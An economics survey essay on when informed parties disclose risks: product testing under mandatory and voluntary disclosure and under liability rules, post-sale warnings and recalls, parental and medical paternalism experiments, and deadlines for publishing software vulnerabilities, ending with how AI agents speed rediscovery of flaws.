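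Now suppose only 25% of products have the lower harm, so the average is 55. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that hasn't tested sells to the top tenth of buyers for 15 each and earns 1.5 per potential buyer. Testing would raise its profit by only 1.75, so no firm tests. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers expect a harm of 57.1 from a firm that discloses nothing, and that firm earns 1.29. Testing now raises profit by 2.18, so the low-cost firms test. A quarter of them find that the harm is 40, publish the result, and sell to people who would otherwise not have bought.

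| Share of products with the lower harm | Disclosure rule | Firms that test | Average gain per potential buyer, after testing costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Mandatory | Half | 7.9 |
| 80% | Voluntary | Half | 7.0 |
| 25% | Mandatory | None | 1.50 |
| 25% | Voluntary | Half | 1.63 |

Voluntary disclosure is slightly better in the second case, but only because the testing cost of 2 lies between 1.75 and 2.18. Testing is worth 2.25 to the firm and its buyers together, but under mandatory disclosure the firm gets too little of that gain to cover the cost. When demand is linear, it gets exactly half. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in a working-paper version of the article, note that in an earlier model by Shavell, sellers got the whole gain and mandatory disclosure was always better. Letting firms hide bad news is therefore a rather crude way to reward testing. Polinsky and Shavell could not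 find a simple condition that determines which rule is better in general.

A government could instead require the tests. If it could do this perfectly, mandatory disclosure would be the better rule, because it would no longer discourage manufacturers from learning about risks. But regulators don't know everything worth testing. When Polinsky and Shavell wrote, US rules required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier rider or for how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

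### How liability changes disclosure

Under a *negligence* rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care in making the product than the court thinks it should have. If courts set the standard at the best level of care, firms meet it and pay nothing. Buyers bear the remaining harm, so they still care about the risk, and as before, either disclosure rule can be the better one.

Under *strict liability* the firm pays for all harm, however careful it was. Buyers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. Information still affects what people buy, because a firm that learns its product is dangerous expects to pay more in compensation and raises its price.

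Strict liability leads to the same sales as mandatory disclosure without liability. A firm that discloses a harm h and charges p sells to everyone who values the product at more than p + h. A strictly liable firm can charge p + h, sell to the same people, and pay out h on average, so it still keeps an average of p per sale. Its profit and its incentive to test are therefore the same. In the second example, no firm would test under strict liability, and the average gain would again be 1.50. Voluntary disclosure without liability does slightly better, but this comparison ignores the care that liability leads firms to take in making the product.

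The equivalence also assumes that buyers can do nothing to protect themselves. Some drugs are safer when patients take them with meals, and a patient who expects full compensation has little reason to do so. Courts can deal with this by denying compensation to careless buyers. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a strictly liable firm then wants to disclose even bad news, because buyers who know the risk take the right precautions.

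In practice, buyers usually bear part of the loss because they have to pay lawyers and prove what caused the harm. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum) shows that buyers may then be able to infer a product's safety from its price. Suppose that in the first example courts make firms pay half of any harm. An ignorant firm charges 28 and sells to everyone. A firm that knows its harm is 60 would owe 30 on each sale, so it would lose money charging 28. It charges more and sells only to the top tenth of buyers, and the higher price reveals that its product is dangerous.

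In Daughety and Reinganum's model, every firm knows whether its product is safe. If firms bear little of the loss, safer products cost more to supply, and a safe firm can show that its product is safe by charging a high price. A firm with a riskier product won't copy that price, because it earns more on each sale and so loses more by selling less. But at the high price too few people buy the safe product, so mandatory disclosure can help if it is cheap enough. If firms bear most of the loss, the safer product is cheaper to supply once they count expected compensation, and a safe firm typically signals safety with a low price. Disclosure would let the firm charge more, which makes society worse off even when disclosure is free.

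### Warning or recalling after the sale

A firm that learns of a danger only after the sale already has its customers' money, so without liability it gains nothing by warning them. Spier (2011), in *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn*, asks which liability rule would give the firm a reason to act.

Suppose the owners of a product value continuing to use it at between 20 and 120, spread evenly. They all use it because they expect a harm of 10. The firm then discovers that the harm is 60. The 40% of owners who value use at less than 60 should stop, which would save them an average of 20 each, or 8 per owner across all owners. If contacting everyone costs 5 per owner, a warning is worth sending.

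Under strict liability, a warning alone doesn't change owners' behavior, because they expect to be compensated for any harm. The firm has to pay them to stop using the product. Its best offer is 40, which a fifth of owners accept. The firm saves 20 on each owner who accepts, or an average of 4 across all owners, which is less than the cost of contacting them. It therefore does nothing, although the buyback would have saved the firm and its customers a combined 6 per owner.

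Spier shows that this is a general problem. The firm offers too little because it is the only buyer. It also holds buybacks too rarely, because it ignores the gain to owners who are paid more than the product is worth to them.

A *post-sale duty to warn* works better in her model. The firm has to pay for harm only if it stayed silent when a warning was worth its cost. In the example, it can spend 5 per owner on a warning or risk paying 60, so it warns. Owners then bear their own losses, and the 40% who should stop using the product do so. In 1998 the American Law Institute included such a duty in its influential summary of US product law, and by the time Spier wrote, more than 30 states had adopted some version.

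To apply the duty accurately, a court has to know what the firm knew about the harm, what continued use was worth to owners, and how much it would have cost to reach them. Spier calls these requirements "heroic assumptions". Strict liability requires the court to observe only the injuries, so it may be the best practical option even though it performs worse in theory.

Spier also finds that firms invest most in safe design when they have no liability, and least when they have a duty to warn. Buyers who know that nobody will warn them later will pay more for a safer product at the start. The duty to warn still produces the best overall outcome, provided buyers can see how much the firm has invested. If they can't, strict liability may be better, because a firm that can shift the harm to the owner by issuing a warning has little reason to design safe products.

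A recall can combine disclosure with restriction, though owners can usually ignore it. When Williams-Sonoma found in 2000 that some of its gas grills were defective, it used credit card records to contact nearly 1,000 customers and offered them the $200 price plus a $50 gift certificate. Customers returned all but two of the grills. BernzOMatic began recalling gas heaters in 1987 after almost forty deaths. It offered $250 for heaters that had cost $35, but Spier cites an estimate that more than 7,000 of the 40,000 sold were still in use. An inadequate price can't explain why so many remained in use, but many owners may never have heard of the offer.

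Liability can also make recalls less likely. According to Spier's summary of work by the legal scholar Ben-Shahar, strictly liable firms keep dangerous products on sale too long, because withdrawing a product looks like an admission of guilt and encourages victims to sue. US federal courts address this by refusing to treat a recall as evidence of fault. Another deterrent, according to In Compliance Magazine, is that a firm can be liable for carrying out a voluntary recall negligently.

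*Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011) considers whether owners who ignore a recall should lose their right to compensation. More owners would then return the product, but the firm might issue fewer recalls, so the rule could help or hurt overall.

### Buyers who don't know there is a risk

The buyers in these models know a risk might exist, even if they don't know how large it is. Someone who has never heard of a substance in food can't wonder why the label doesn't mention it. *Worried about Adverse Product Effects* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2010) compares uncertain buyers with unaware ones. Uncertain buyers become suspicious when a firm says nothing, so if disclosure is free, every firm discloses. Unaware buyers assume the product is harmless, so the firm has no reason to tell them about the substance, even when its product contains very little of it, and no reason to reduce the amount.

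Suppose a monopolist's product would have a quality of 2 without a harmful substance, and the substance lowers it by anything from 0 to 1. Disclosure is free. If buyers are aware of the substance, they gain 7 on average and the firm earns 14, in units scaled to give whole numbers. If buyers are unaware of it, they gain nothing and the firm earns 24. The total rises from 21 to 24 because a monopolist normally sells too little, and unaware buyers buy more. In Li and colleagues' model, unawareness may raise or lower this total, but it always leaves buyers worse off.

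Disclosure is harder still when only some buyers are aware of the danger. Advertising that a product contains little of the substance reassures those buyers but alerts the others. In the example, if half the buyers are aware, the substance is always harmful, and advertising is free and reaches everyone, a firm advertises only when its product contains less than a third of the maximum amount.

A public authority can solve the basic problem by announcing that the substance is harmful. Buyers who know this then demand to know how much of it each product contains. Li and colleagues find that buyers can be worse off if the law also forces every firm to state the amount. When stating it is costly, some firms leave the market, and buyers lose products that were still worth having.

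Their model assumes the firm already knows about the harm. If the firm had to pay to find out, it would also have no reason to test while buyers were unaware of the harm. In the second numerical example, buyers would all pay 50 for a product with an average harm of 55, and the average outcome would be −3. Mandatory disclosure would not help, because a firm that never tests has nothing to disclose. Someone would have to require the tests or alert the public first.

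Li and colleagues cite research on Los Angeles restaurants, which had to display hygiene grades in their windows from 1998. Hygiene scores rose, fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning, and customers became more responsive to hygiene. Li and colleagues suggest that many diners had been unaware of the risk, but concede that the findings don't rule out ordinary uncertainty.

### What the results require of buyers and courts

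Without liability, voluntary disclosure depends on buyers being suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this in a laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players responding to them were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. Someone who buys a car or takes a course of medicine rarely gets such feedback.

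When buyers don't suspect silent firms at all, a firm with bad news can charge more, and a firm that doesn't test isn't penalized. The effect on testing can be small. In the second example, the value of a test to the firm falls only from 2.18 to 2.13, still above its cost of 2. The damage is larger when buyers are completely unaware of the risk.

Strict liability doesn't depend on what buyers infer about the risk, because the price covers the expected harm even if they have never heard of it. But courts have to connect each injury to the product, and the firm must be able to pay. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015), a survey of the theory, doesn't cover firms that cannot pay or buyers who don't act rationally.

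If buyers count on compensation that never comes, the result can be as bad as when they are unaware of the risk. In the second example, they would again all pay 50 for a product with an average harm of 55, and the outcome would again be −3. Spier suggests courts could multiply the damages in successful cases where victims have trouble proving what injured them. That would give the firm more reason to recall the product, but not to offer the right price for it, because owners would demand more to give up their right to sue.

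Multiplying damages doesn't help if no lawsuit succeeds. A product might slightly raise the rate of a common cancer twenty years after use. No patient could then show what caused the illness, and few buyers would have thought to ask about the risk, so liability and voluntary disclosure would give the firm little reason to investigate. The argument for letting a regulator refuse approval until it sees test results is much stronger here than in Hanson's model, where the regulator already knows the risk and could simply tell people.

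## Parents, doctors and others who decide for people they care about

The manufacturers in these models disclose a danger only when doing so is profitable. Parents and doctors usually care about the person at risk, and in the simple model that is enough for them to disclose the danger, because a party with no money at stake warns users at any positive α. But in the simple model, people learn about the danger only from the informed party, and bad news does no harm in itself. In reality, children also learn from their own mistakes, and a frightening diagnosis can make a patient miserable. So someone who cares completely about another person may still leave them less informed than they could be.

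### Correcting a child's mistakes

*Parental Guidance and Supervised Learning* (Lizzeri and Siniscalchi, 2007) models a parent who cares only about the child's welfare. The child performs a task in every period, and the parent can help only in the early ones. The parent knows the right way to do the task on average, while the child has to guess. After the child acts on his guess, the parent can correct some of the error, and the child suffers a loss equal to the square of what remains. He then sees the result and revises his guess. He cannot tell how much his parent affected the result, so he learns from it as if he had acted alone.

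Suppose the child's guess is off by 10 and there are two periods, with the parent present only in the first. When the child revises his guess, he gives equal weight to his old guess and to the result he has just seen. The losses below leave out random variation, which adds the same amount under every policy.

| Parent's policy | Error the child suffers now | Error he makes later | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
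| Correct nothing | 10 | 5 | 125 |
| Correct everything | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Double the error, to teach a lesson | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Correct 60% | 4 | 8 | 80 |

Correcting 60% of the error is the best policy here. If the parent corrects everything, the child sees nothing go wrong and keeps his bad guess. Letting him suffer an error of 1 would add only 1 to the loss now and would cut the later loss from 100 to about 90. Correcting nothing is also a mistake, because reducing the first error from 10 to 9 cuts the immediate loss by 19 and raises the later loss by only about 5.

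Lizzeri and Siniscalchi prove that the best correction is always partial. It is smaller when the parent cares more about the future and when the child will spend more time alone. With ten later periods instead of one, the parent in the example should correct only 28% of the error. The figure does not fall to zero, because the child keeps learning after the parent is gone.

The parent in this model cannot explain or demonstrate the task, though Lizzeri and Siniscalchi acknowledge that real parents do both. If the child believed an explanation, both errors would disappear, so the model does not show that a loving parent would rather shelter a child than tell him the truth. It applies when telling doesn't work, as with a toddler who has to touch the radiator to believe that it is hot. It also includes a harm from restriction that the simple model leaves out, because a sheltered child becomes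 more confident in a wrong guess that seems to have worked. In the simple model, a ban doesn't change people's beliefs.

Studies of identical twins provide some indirect evidence for the model. In most of them, the traits of twins raised apart are at least 90% as correlated as those of twins raised together, which behavioural geneticists usually take to mean that parents have little effect. Lizzeri and Siniscalchi offer another explanation. Adopted children tend to differ more from their parents, who therefore see more to correct and shelter them more. Sheltered twins have fewer experiences that could make them different, even in separate homes. A 1982 study by Janet Hoopes found adoptive mothers more protective. But Lizzeri and Siniscalchi concede that parents who simply wanted their children to be like them would produce a similar pattern, so the twin studies cannot show that parents intervene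 for the child's sake.

### Softening bad news

A teaching case in the AMA Journal of Ethics, *Case and Commentary* (2015), describes a doctor about to give a general anaesthetic to a healthy but very anxious patient. The doctor wonders whether to mention every risk, including death. She remembers a lecture in which an anaesthetist invoked "therapeutic privilege", the idea that a doctor may withhold information that would itself harm the patient. But she worries that if she withheld risks, the patient's consent would not be truly informed.

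In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) brought this problem into economics by asking how much an expert should tell someone whose beliefs directly affect their well-being. In *Emotional Agency*, Kőszegi (2006) extended their model to cases where someone must also choose a treatment and the expert cannot prove what she knows. The doctor in his model has no fees or reputation to consider and wants exactly what the patient wants, a mixture of good health later and hope now.

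Suppose patients' prospects are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Those above 50 should have aggressive treatment, and those below 50 should have palliative care, which aims at comfort. The wrong choice lowers a patient's health by 2 points for every point between their prospects and 50. A patient's welfare is the average of their actual health and the health they expect.

The doctor can convey only the treatment she recommends. If she could put the same recommendation in kinder or harsher words, she would always choose the kinder ones, and patients would learn to ignore the wording.

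If patients think the doctor follows the rule exactly, they expect health of 75 when she recommends aggressive treatment and 25 when she recommends palliative care. For a patient at 45, aggressive treatment would lower health by 10 points but raise hope by 50, so the doctor recommends it. Patients who understand her motives then discount her recommendations. In equilibrium, she recommends palliative care only below about 28. Patients expect health of about 58 when she recommends aggressive treatment and 14 when she recommends palliative care, so both recommendations are worse news than if patients thought she followed the rule.

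Average health falls from 50 to about 45. Average hope falls by the same amount, because patients who understand the doctor are right on average about their prospects. A doctor who cared only about physical health would leave patients with better health and more hope on average. Both losses grow as feelings matter more. If hope made up three quarters of welfare, the first doctor would recommend palliative care only below about 6, and average health and hope would both fall to about 31.

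A doctor can't easily avoid this by ignoring patients' feelings. Kőszegi points out that fear can cause insomnia and depression and can affect whether patients follow their treatment, so even a doctor who cares only about health has to consider that fear.

Softening does work on patients who take every recommendation at face value. In the example, the doctor recommends palliative care to such patients only below 25. Their health averages about 44, but their hope averages 62.5, and their welfare averages 53 instead of 50. This is a benefit only if false hope should count as part of welfare.

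The patient's right to refuse limits the damage. If the advice became so slanted that following it was worse than ignoring it, a patient who understood this would ignore it. There is no such limit when the informed party acts without asking. Kőszegi gives the example of an army holding a city that is hard to defend. If commanders fight there whenever they expect to win, everyone can infer from a withdrawal that the war is going badly. To avoid revealing this, commanders also fight when the battle is hopeless, and soldiers guess why. The army might do better to commit in advance to giving up the city, whatever its commanders learn.

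A binding professional rule would solve the doctor's problem, and patients would want her to follow one if they could choose before falling ill. But doctors are most valuable in cases that no rule describes in advance. Explaining the rule can even make matters worse, because patients who know that doctors send people to hospital only for very bad results will learn their own result when they are sent there.

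Kőszegi suggests that the US Department of Homeland Security used a cruder solution after 2001, keeping its terrorism alert high nearly all the time so that a warning frightened few people. Officials who feared blame for a missed attack would also have kept the alert high, so the policy is weak evidence that they wanted to avoid frightening the public.

### Test results a doctor can show

Unraveling may force a doctor to share news she can prove. Kőszegi explains that in Caplin and Leahy's model, an expert who certainly knows the facts and can prove them discloses everything, even though she cares about the patient's feelings.

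It does matter if the doctor might not have a result yet. Suppose half of doctors have no result and the patient has no treatment to choose. A doctor with a result then shows it if it is above about 41, and otherwise lets the patient think it hasn't arrived. The manufacturers who hid harms above 59 did the same, but for money.

If the patient also has to make a decision, the doctor may disclose good results and very bad ones but hide those in between. A patient who doesn't know about a very bad result could make a serious mistake, and the doctor would rather frighten them than let that happen. With a moderately bad result, the fear would do more harm than the mistake. A patient who hears nothing can therefore reasonably conclude that nothing is terribly wrong, but not that all is well.

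Information about risk doesn't always frighten people, though the discussion so far assumes it does. *Who's afraid of informed consent?* reports a trial in which 96 men about to have hernia operations in Sheffield randomly received either a simple or a detailed description of possible complications. The average anxiety score in the detailed group rose from 33.7 to 34.8, a change small enough to be chance. This is a good reason to doubt that routine consent forms terrify people, though a hernia repair is much less frightening than a cancer diagnosis. Some people do avoid medical news. Kőszegi's earlier note, *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (2003), models patients whose anxiety leads them to avoid doctors or information they could easily get. A doctor who respects such a patient's wishes might have to say less.

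### Experiments on overruling other people

These models assume what the informed party wants. Experimenters can instead give people power over someone else's choice and observe how they use it. Grossmann's architects, all students, could let a chooser decide freely or impose an option on him. The options were a sure sum and a lottery that paid only one euro more on average and paid nothing one time in five.

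His first experiment, in 2023, had 300 architects. Each decided for choosers who had seen between 0 and 1,000 draws from the lottery, and for one who knew the exact odds. Architects intervened less often when the chooser had seen more draws. The second, in 2024, had 600 architects, of whom 22% overruled a chooser who knew nothing about the odds and just under 8% overruled one who knew them exactly.

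Architects also decided for a chooser who was equally likely to know everything or nothing. Here 31% intervened, although one would expect a rate between 8% and 22%. Grossmann can only speculate about why. If regulators react the same way, they could restrict access more when users differ in what they know than when every user is ignorant.

About 80% of architects told the chooser the odds when that was the only thing they could do. The figure was almost the same among the 290 architects who could also impose an option:

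| | Left the choice free | Imposed an option |
|---|---|---|
| Told the chooser the odds | 221 | 15 |
| Did not tell him | 41 | 13 |

Most people preferred informing to imposing. Those who kept the odds to themselves were nearly four times as likely to impose something as those who shared them. Architects were about 13 percentage points less likely to tell the chooser the odds when they expected his mistakes to lead him to the option they preferred. This result agrees with Grossmann's theory, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. Informing the chooser was free and unlikely to upset him, so the experiment provides little evidence about doctors with bad news to give.

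Grossmann's results agree with those of *Free to Fail? Paternalistic Preferences in the United States* (Bartling and colleagues, 2023). According to Grossmann, few of the American participants in that study restricted another person's choice, while a large majority passed on true information. Participants could either inform or restrict, but not both, so the experiment could not identify people who withhold information and then restrict the choice.

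Some people intervene even when nobody lacks information. In *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021), Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels let some people, called architects, remove options from someone else's menu of earlier and later payments. According to Grossmann, architects removed impatient options even though the consequences of each were perfectly clear. Architects tended to push choosers towards what the architects themselves would have chosen, while leaving some room for choice. Economists call this "projective paternalism".

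### Respecting a user's wishes and overriding them

The weight α measures how much an informed party cares about users, but it doesn't distinguish between ideas of what is good for them. One party may want users to get what they would choose if they knew the facts. Another may want what it thinks is good for them, whatever they would choose. A third may protect itself and describe this as concern for others.

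In the basic example, informed users go ahead if they value the activity at more than the harm of 80. A party that respects their wishes warns them and lets the fifth who value it most continue. A party that thinks users should count the harm as 100 prefers a ban, because it believes this fifth would lose 10 each on average. A party that loses 10 from blame each time someone uses the product also prefers a ban, unless its α is at least 1. An outside observer would see the same ban in both cases and would probably hear the same explanation. The regulators in Hanson's model, who want less use than informed users do, could have either motive.

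Philosophers disagree about whether a party that respects users' wishes can be paternalistic. Richard Arneson and Danny Scoccia limit the word to interventions that conflict with what the person would want if informed. On that view, pulling Mill's walker back from the bridge is not paternalism. Grossmann objects that a policy applies to many people, some of whom know the facts and would take the risk anyway. He adds that whoever intervenes must also decide which facts are relevant. His objection is strong for a law that applies to everyone but much weaker for a doctor who can ask her patient.

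People who decide for others can also easily mistake a considered choice for an ignorant one. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues compared doctors and their close relatives with similar patients who had no medical expert in the family. The patients without an expert followed medical guidelines 54.4% of the time, and the doctors and their relatives did so 3.8 percentage points less often. The gap was wider for guidelines with a weaker medical rationale. A doctor may therefore be wrong to assume that patients would follow a guideline if they understood it.

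An experimenter can separate the three motives by changing one condition at a time:

| Change | Party that wants what users want | Party with its own view of their good | Self-interested party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users learn all the facts | Stops intervening | May continue | Continues if it gains |
| The party learns what informed users would choose | Imposes that, if anything | May impose something else | Imposes whatever pays |
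| The party earns money from one option | Does not change | Does not change | Favours that option |

Grossmann made the first two changes. Of the 132 architects who overruled the ignorant chooser, 120 let the informed one choose, so most were apparently reacting to his ignorance. But when architects overruled someone, they tended to impose the option they preferred themselves. This could be an honest mistake, because people tend to think that others share their tastes. Architects who preferred the sure sum guessed that about 76% of informed people would choose it, while those who preferred the lottery guessed 60%.

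To rule this out, Grossmann told architects which option a particular chooser would have picked if he had known the odds. Among the 188 who then intervened, learning that the chooser preferred the sure sum made them about 25 percentage points more likely to impose it. Preferring it themselves made them about 13 points more likely to do so, though that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 25. In Grossmann's model, the estimated weight on the architect's own preference is 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. An architect who wanted only what the chooser wanted would have a weight of zero. In an investment experiment by Buckle and Luhan (2023), financial advisers who could overrule investors also drew on both their own preferences and the investor's.

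Some architects imposed the sure sum even though they and the chooser both preferred the lottery. They may have thought caution was better for him. They may also have wanted to avoid feeling responsible if he ended up with nothing, which would be a mild form of self-interest.

None of these experiments makes the third change. Grossmann's architects earned the same whatever the chooser received, and he describes the earlier studies as also dealing with choices that affect only the chooser. The experiments can therefore distinguish respect for a person's wishes from a belief about what is good for him, but they cannot show how strong either motive remains when the decider's own money is at stake.

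Doctors often have money at stake. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2024) review research on how doctors make decisions and list financial incentives among the influences, along with beliefs, training and lack of time. A fee for each operation would push a doctor towards aggressive treatment, but so would the wish to give a dying patient hope. If doctors on a fixed salary recommended such treatment just as often for similar patients, fees would be an unlikely explanation.

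## Software flaws and the timing of publication

Unlike a doctor's warning to a patient, a public warning about a security flaw in a program also reaches people who want to exploit the flaw. Users often cannot protect themselves until the *vendor* (the company or group that maintains the program) releases a *patch* (an update that closes the flaw). Before then, the announcement may help attackers more than users. Whoever finds the flaw therefore has to decide whether and when to publish it.

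People who found software flaws used to tell the vendor privately and wait, sometimes for a long time. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, recounts how impatience with slow vendors led in the 1990s to public mailing lists where finders described flaws before any patch existed. *Coordinated disclosure*, also called responsible disclosure, is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately, sets a deadline, and publishes as soon as the patch is ready or the deadline passes. CERT/CC, a US centre that mediates between finders and vendors, gave vendors 45 days, with extensions for difficult flaws. The industry norm later became 90 days with a possible extension of 30, according to Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*.

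### How long to give the vendor

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator who sets the disclosure deadline and a vendor who decides when to patch. The vendor would rather develop the patch slowly, because hurrying is expensive. But the longer the vendor takes, the more likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves.

Let s be the amount the vendor saves by waiting one more day to patch the flaw. This amount falls as the work nears completion. Let l be the loss users expect that day while the flaw is secret. This loss rises over time. If the vendor bears only a fraction v of users' losses, it patches when s falls to v × l. Patching earlier, when s equals l, would minimize the total cost to the vendor and its users. Once the flaw is public, users without a patch lose a larger amount L each day, so the vendor patches as soon as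 s falls to v × L.

A simplified example shows what this implies for the deadline. Suppose the vendor could finish the patch by day 200 without hurrying, and each day of delay before then saves it $100 times the number of days left until day 200. While the flaw is secret, users expect to lose $100 on day 1, $200 on day 2, and so on. If the flaw is public and there is no patch, they lose $56,000 a day. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, for instance by paying compensation. For now, assume everyone installs the patch as soon as it is released.

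With no deadline, the vendor patches on day 160. Another day's delay would then save it $4,000 and cost users $16,000, of which the vendor bears a quarter, also $4,000. The best day to patch is day 100, when another day's delay would save the vendor $10,000 and cost users the same amount. If the flaw is already public, each day's delay costs the vendor $14,000, so it patches on day 60, when the saving from another day's delay has fallen to that amount.

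| Deadline | Day the patch arrives | Cost of hurrying ($ thousand) | Users' losses ($ thousand) | Total ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 60 | 980 | 3,360 | 4,340 |
| 30 days | 60 | 980 | 1,725 | 2,705 |
| 60 days | 60 | 980 | 180 | 1,160 |
| 90 days | 90 | 605 | 405 | 1,010 |
| 100 days | 100 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| No deadline | 160 | 80 | 1,280 | 1,360 |

Immediate publication brings the patch 100 days sooner but leaves users exposed for 60 days, which makes it by far the worst policy in this example. With a deadline of 100 days, the vendor patches in time and nobody has to publish the flaw unpatched. Arora and colleagues likewise find that neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is best, and that the coordinator should allow less time than the vendor wants. The exact deadline matters little in the example, since any deadline between 80 and 120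 days costs at most 4% more than the best one.

The threat works only if publication would hurt the vendor. If this vendor bore a tenth of its users' losses, publication would cost it $5,600 a day, and it would not patch before day 144 under any deadline. A 100-day deadline would then expose users for 44 days, so the best deadline would be 144 days, the shortest the vendor would meet. A vendor that bore all the losses would patch on day 100 without a deadline. Vendors that bear little of their users' losses therefore most need a deadline but are least likely to meet a short one.

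Vendors also differ in how long they need to produce a good patch. For the Microsoft flaws that Ozment examined most closely, patches came 43 to 758 days after the first report, while the developers of the operating system OpenBSD said they could often release a fix within hours. Ozment suspects that much of the difference comes from the testing a commercial vendor has to do. He also describes a model by Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan in which the best deadline depends on the cost of the patch, the danger of the flaw and the users. In that model, when a flaw affects several vendors, no deadline can guarantee that all of them will patch.

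There is some evidence that vendors respond to publication. Ozment reports that Arora and co-authors compared flaws that finders published at once with flaws they first reported privately. Immediate publication made vendors more likely to patch and quicker to do so, but it also increased attacks.

### Users who do not install the patch

A patch protects only the users who install it, and releasing it can show attackers where the flaw was. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security*, model this with a vendor that chooses both how much to invest in security and whether to disclose flaws. In their model, disclosure can help some users at the expense of others.

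Suppose an attack costs each unprotected user 100. Installing a patch takes time and may break something, at a cost spread evenly from 0 to 200 across users. If the vendor releases the patch and announces the flaw, attackers are certain to exploit it. Half the users install the patch, at an average cost of 50. The other half don't, because installing it would cost them more than 100, and they lose 100 each. The average loss across all users is 75.

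If the vendor says nothing and releases no patch, attackers find the flaw themselves with probability p, so the average loss is 100p. Disclosure therefore lowers users' average welfare whenever p is below 0.75. When p is 0.4, disclosure benefits the fifth of users who can install the patch for less than 40 and leaves everyone else worse off. In the simple model of a product hazard, by contrast, a believed warning leaves no user worse off than a ban would.

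The result changes if patches are easy to install. If automatic updates reduced the cost of installation to between 0 and 20, everyone would install the patch, the average loss would be 10, and disclosure would be better for any p above 0.1.

So far p has been fixed, but attackers decide whether to look for flaws. Canann, in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, adds a hacker who must pay to search for a *zero-day*, a flaw for which no patch yet exists. If searching costs more than an attack would earn, the hacker doesn't search, p is zero, and disclosure gives him a flaw he would never have found. If searching costs little, he will attack anyway, and disclosure at least lets users protect themselves. Canann concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when searching costs little.

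In their summary of Canann's model, Landolt and colleagues add that enough users must install the patch for disclosure to reduce the average loss. In the example, if p is 0.9, more than a fifth of users must install it.

### Does finding flaws make software safer?

The deadline model starts after someone has found a flaw. *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) asks whether the finder should tell anyone, including the vendor. If the finder discloses the flaw, the vendor patches it, but attackers exploit it on machines whose owners are slow to install the patch, causing harm P. If the finder keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, it causes no harm. If an attacker finds it, users suffer harm S from a period of secret attacks, then harm P from the public attacks.

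Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if

probability of rediscovery × (S + P) > P

If public attacks do 100 units of harm and secret attacks do 25, disclosure reduces expected harm only if the probability of rediscovery is above 80%. Rescorla assumes that only attackers rediscover flaws, which favours disclosure because a flaw does less harm when another honest researcher finds it later.

To estimate the probability, he looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply of flaws. The fewer flaws a program has left, the harder they should be to find and the more likely two people are to find the same one, so rediscovery should be rare if the supply is nearly endless. In a public database of reported flaws, he found only weak evidence of depletion. Even on assumptions that favoured depletion, half of a program's flaws remained after about two and a half years, and he could not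 rule out no depletion at all.

Rescorla also considered the case in which someone eventually finds every flaw. Secrecy then only postpones the harm, but most people would rather suffer a loss later than now. If society discounts future losses by 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker causes at least 12% more loss than discovery by a researcher. At a discount rate of 12%, it has to cause at least 52% more. Rescorla thought even a 10% difference unlikely, because attackers who use a secret flaw widely tend to reveal it. He argued that the data didn't show enough benefit to justify the effort of finding flaws, though he didn't claim to have proved that finding them is useless.

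His calculation leaves out how the threat of publication affects vendors, which is the main reason for a deadline. He mentions the argument that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software, but says there is no good data to support it.

Ozment challenged the assumption that rediscovery is rare. He went through Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 and checked with the finders whether they had worked independently. Of 182 flaws credited to outside finders, 14 (7.7%) were reported independently by at least two people before Microsoft released a patch. This is probably an undercount, since Microsoft may not have credited every finder and attackers don't report what they find.

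The 7.7% rate covers only the time Microsoft took to write a patch, usually under three months, which is one reason it looks far too low to satisfy Rescorla's condition. If the same share were rediscovered every three months, about 27% of flaws would be found again within a year and 80% within five years. This extrapolation is rough because the easiest flaws are probably rediscovered first. Ozment's count shows that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but it doesn't show that disclosure does more good than harm.

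In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) provided better data on depletion by tracing 140 flaws in OpenBSD to the version of the code that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already present when the study period began. Reports of these old flaws became significantly less frequent over the next seven and a half years, as they should if the supply was running down. The supply ran down slowly, though, as the old flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, chosen because its developers had long made security a priority. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline may reflect less searching. *Software Security Economics*, a study of three other software systems, found no evidence that the rate of fixes declines.

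On this evidence, finding flaws probably slowly improves some well-maintained programs, but Rescorla's doubt remains reasonable for others. When a critic on a mailing list said that researchers often find the same bugs, Rescorla agreed that how often this happens was an open question that needed more study.

### How AI affects the case for waiting

Landolt and colleagues list three conditions under which coordinated disclosure works: attackers do not already know the flaw, the vendor can patch it before anyone else finds it, and users have time to install the patch before attackers can turn it into an attack. They argue that AI is weakening all three conditions.

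Finding a software flaw used to take skills that few people had. According to Landolt and colleagues, AI agents can now easily discover the same flaw independently, so a finder has less reason to assume that nobody else knows about it. In 2005, Ozment named the use of similar tools as a cause of rediscovery, and researchers and attackers who use the same AI model have nearly identical tools. This undermines Rescorla's assumption that people find flaws in random order. The evidence is still indirect, because it shows what the models can do but not how often attackers find the flaws that researchers have reported. Researchers could measure that by repeating Ozment's count for flaws found with AI.

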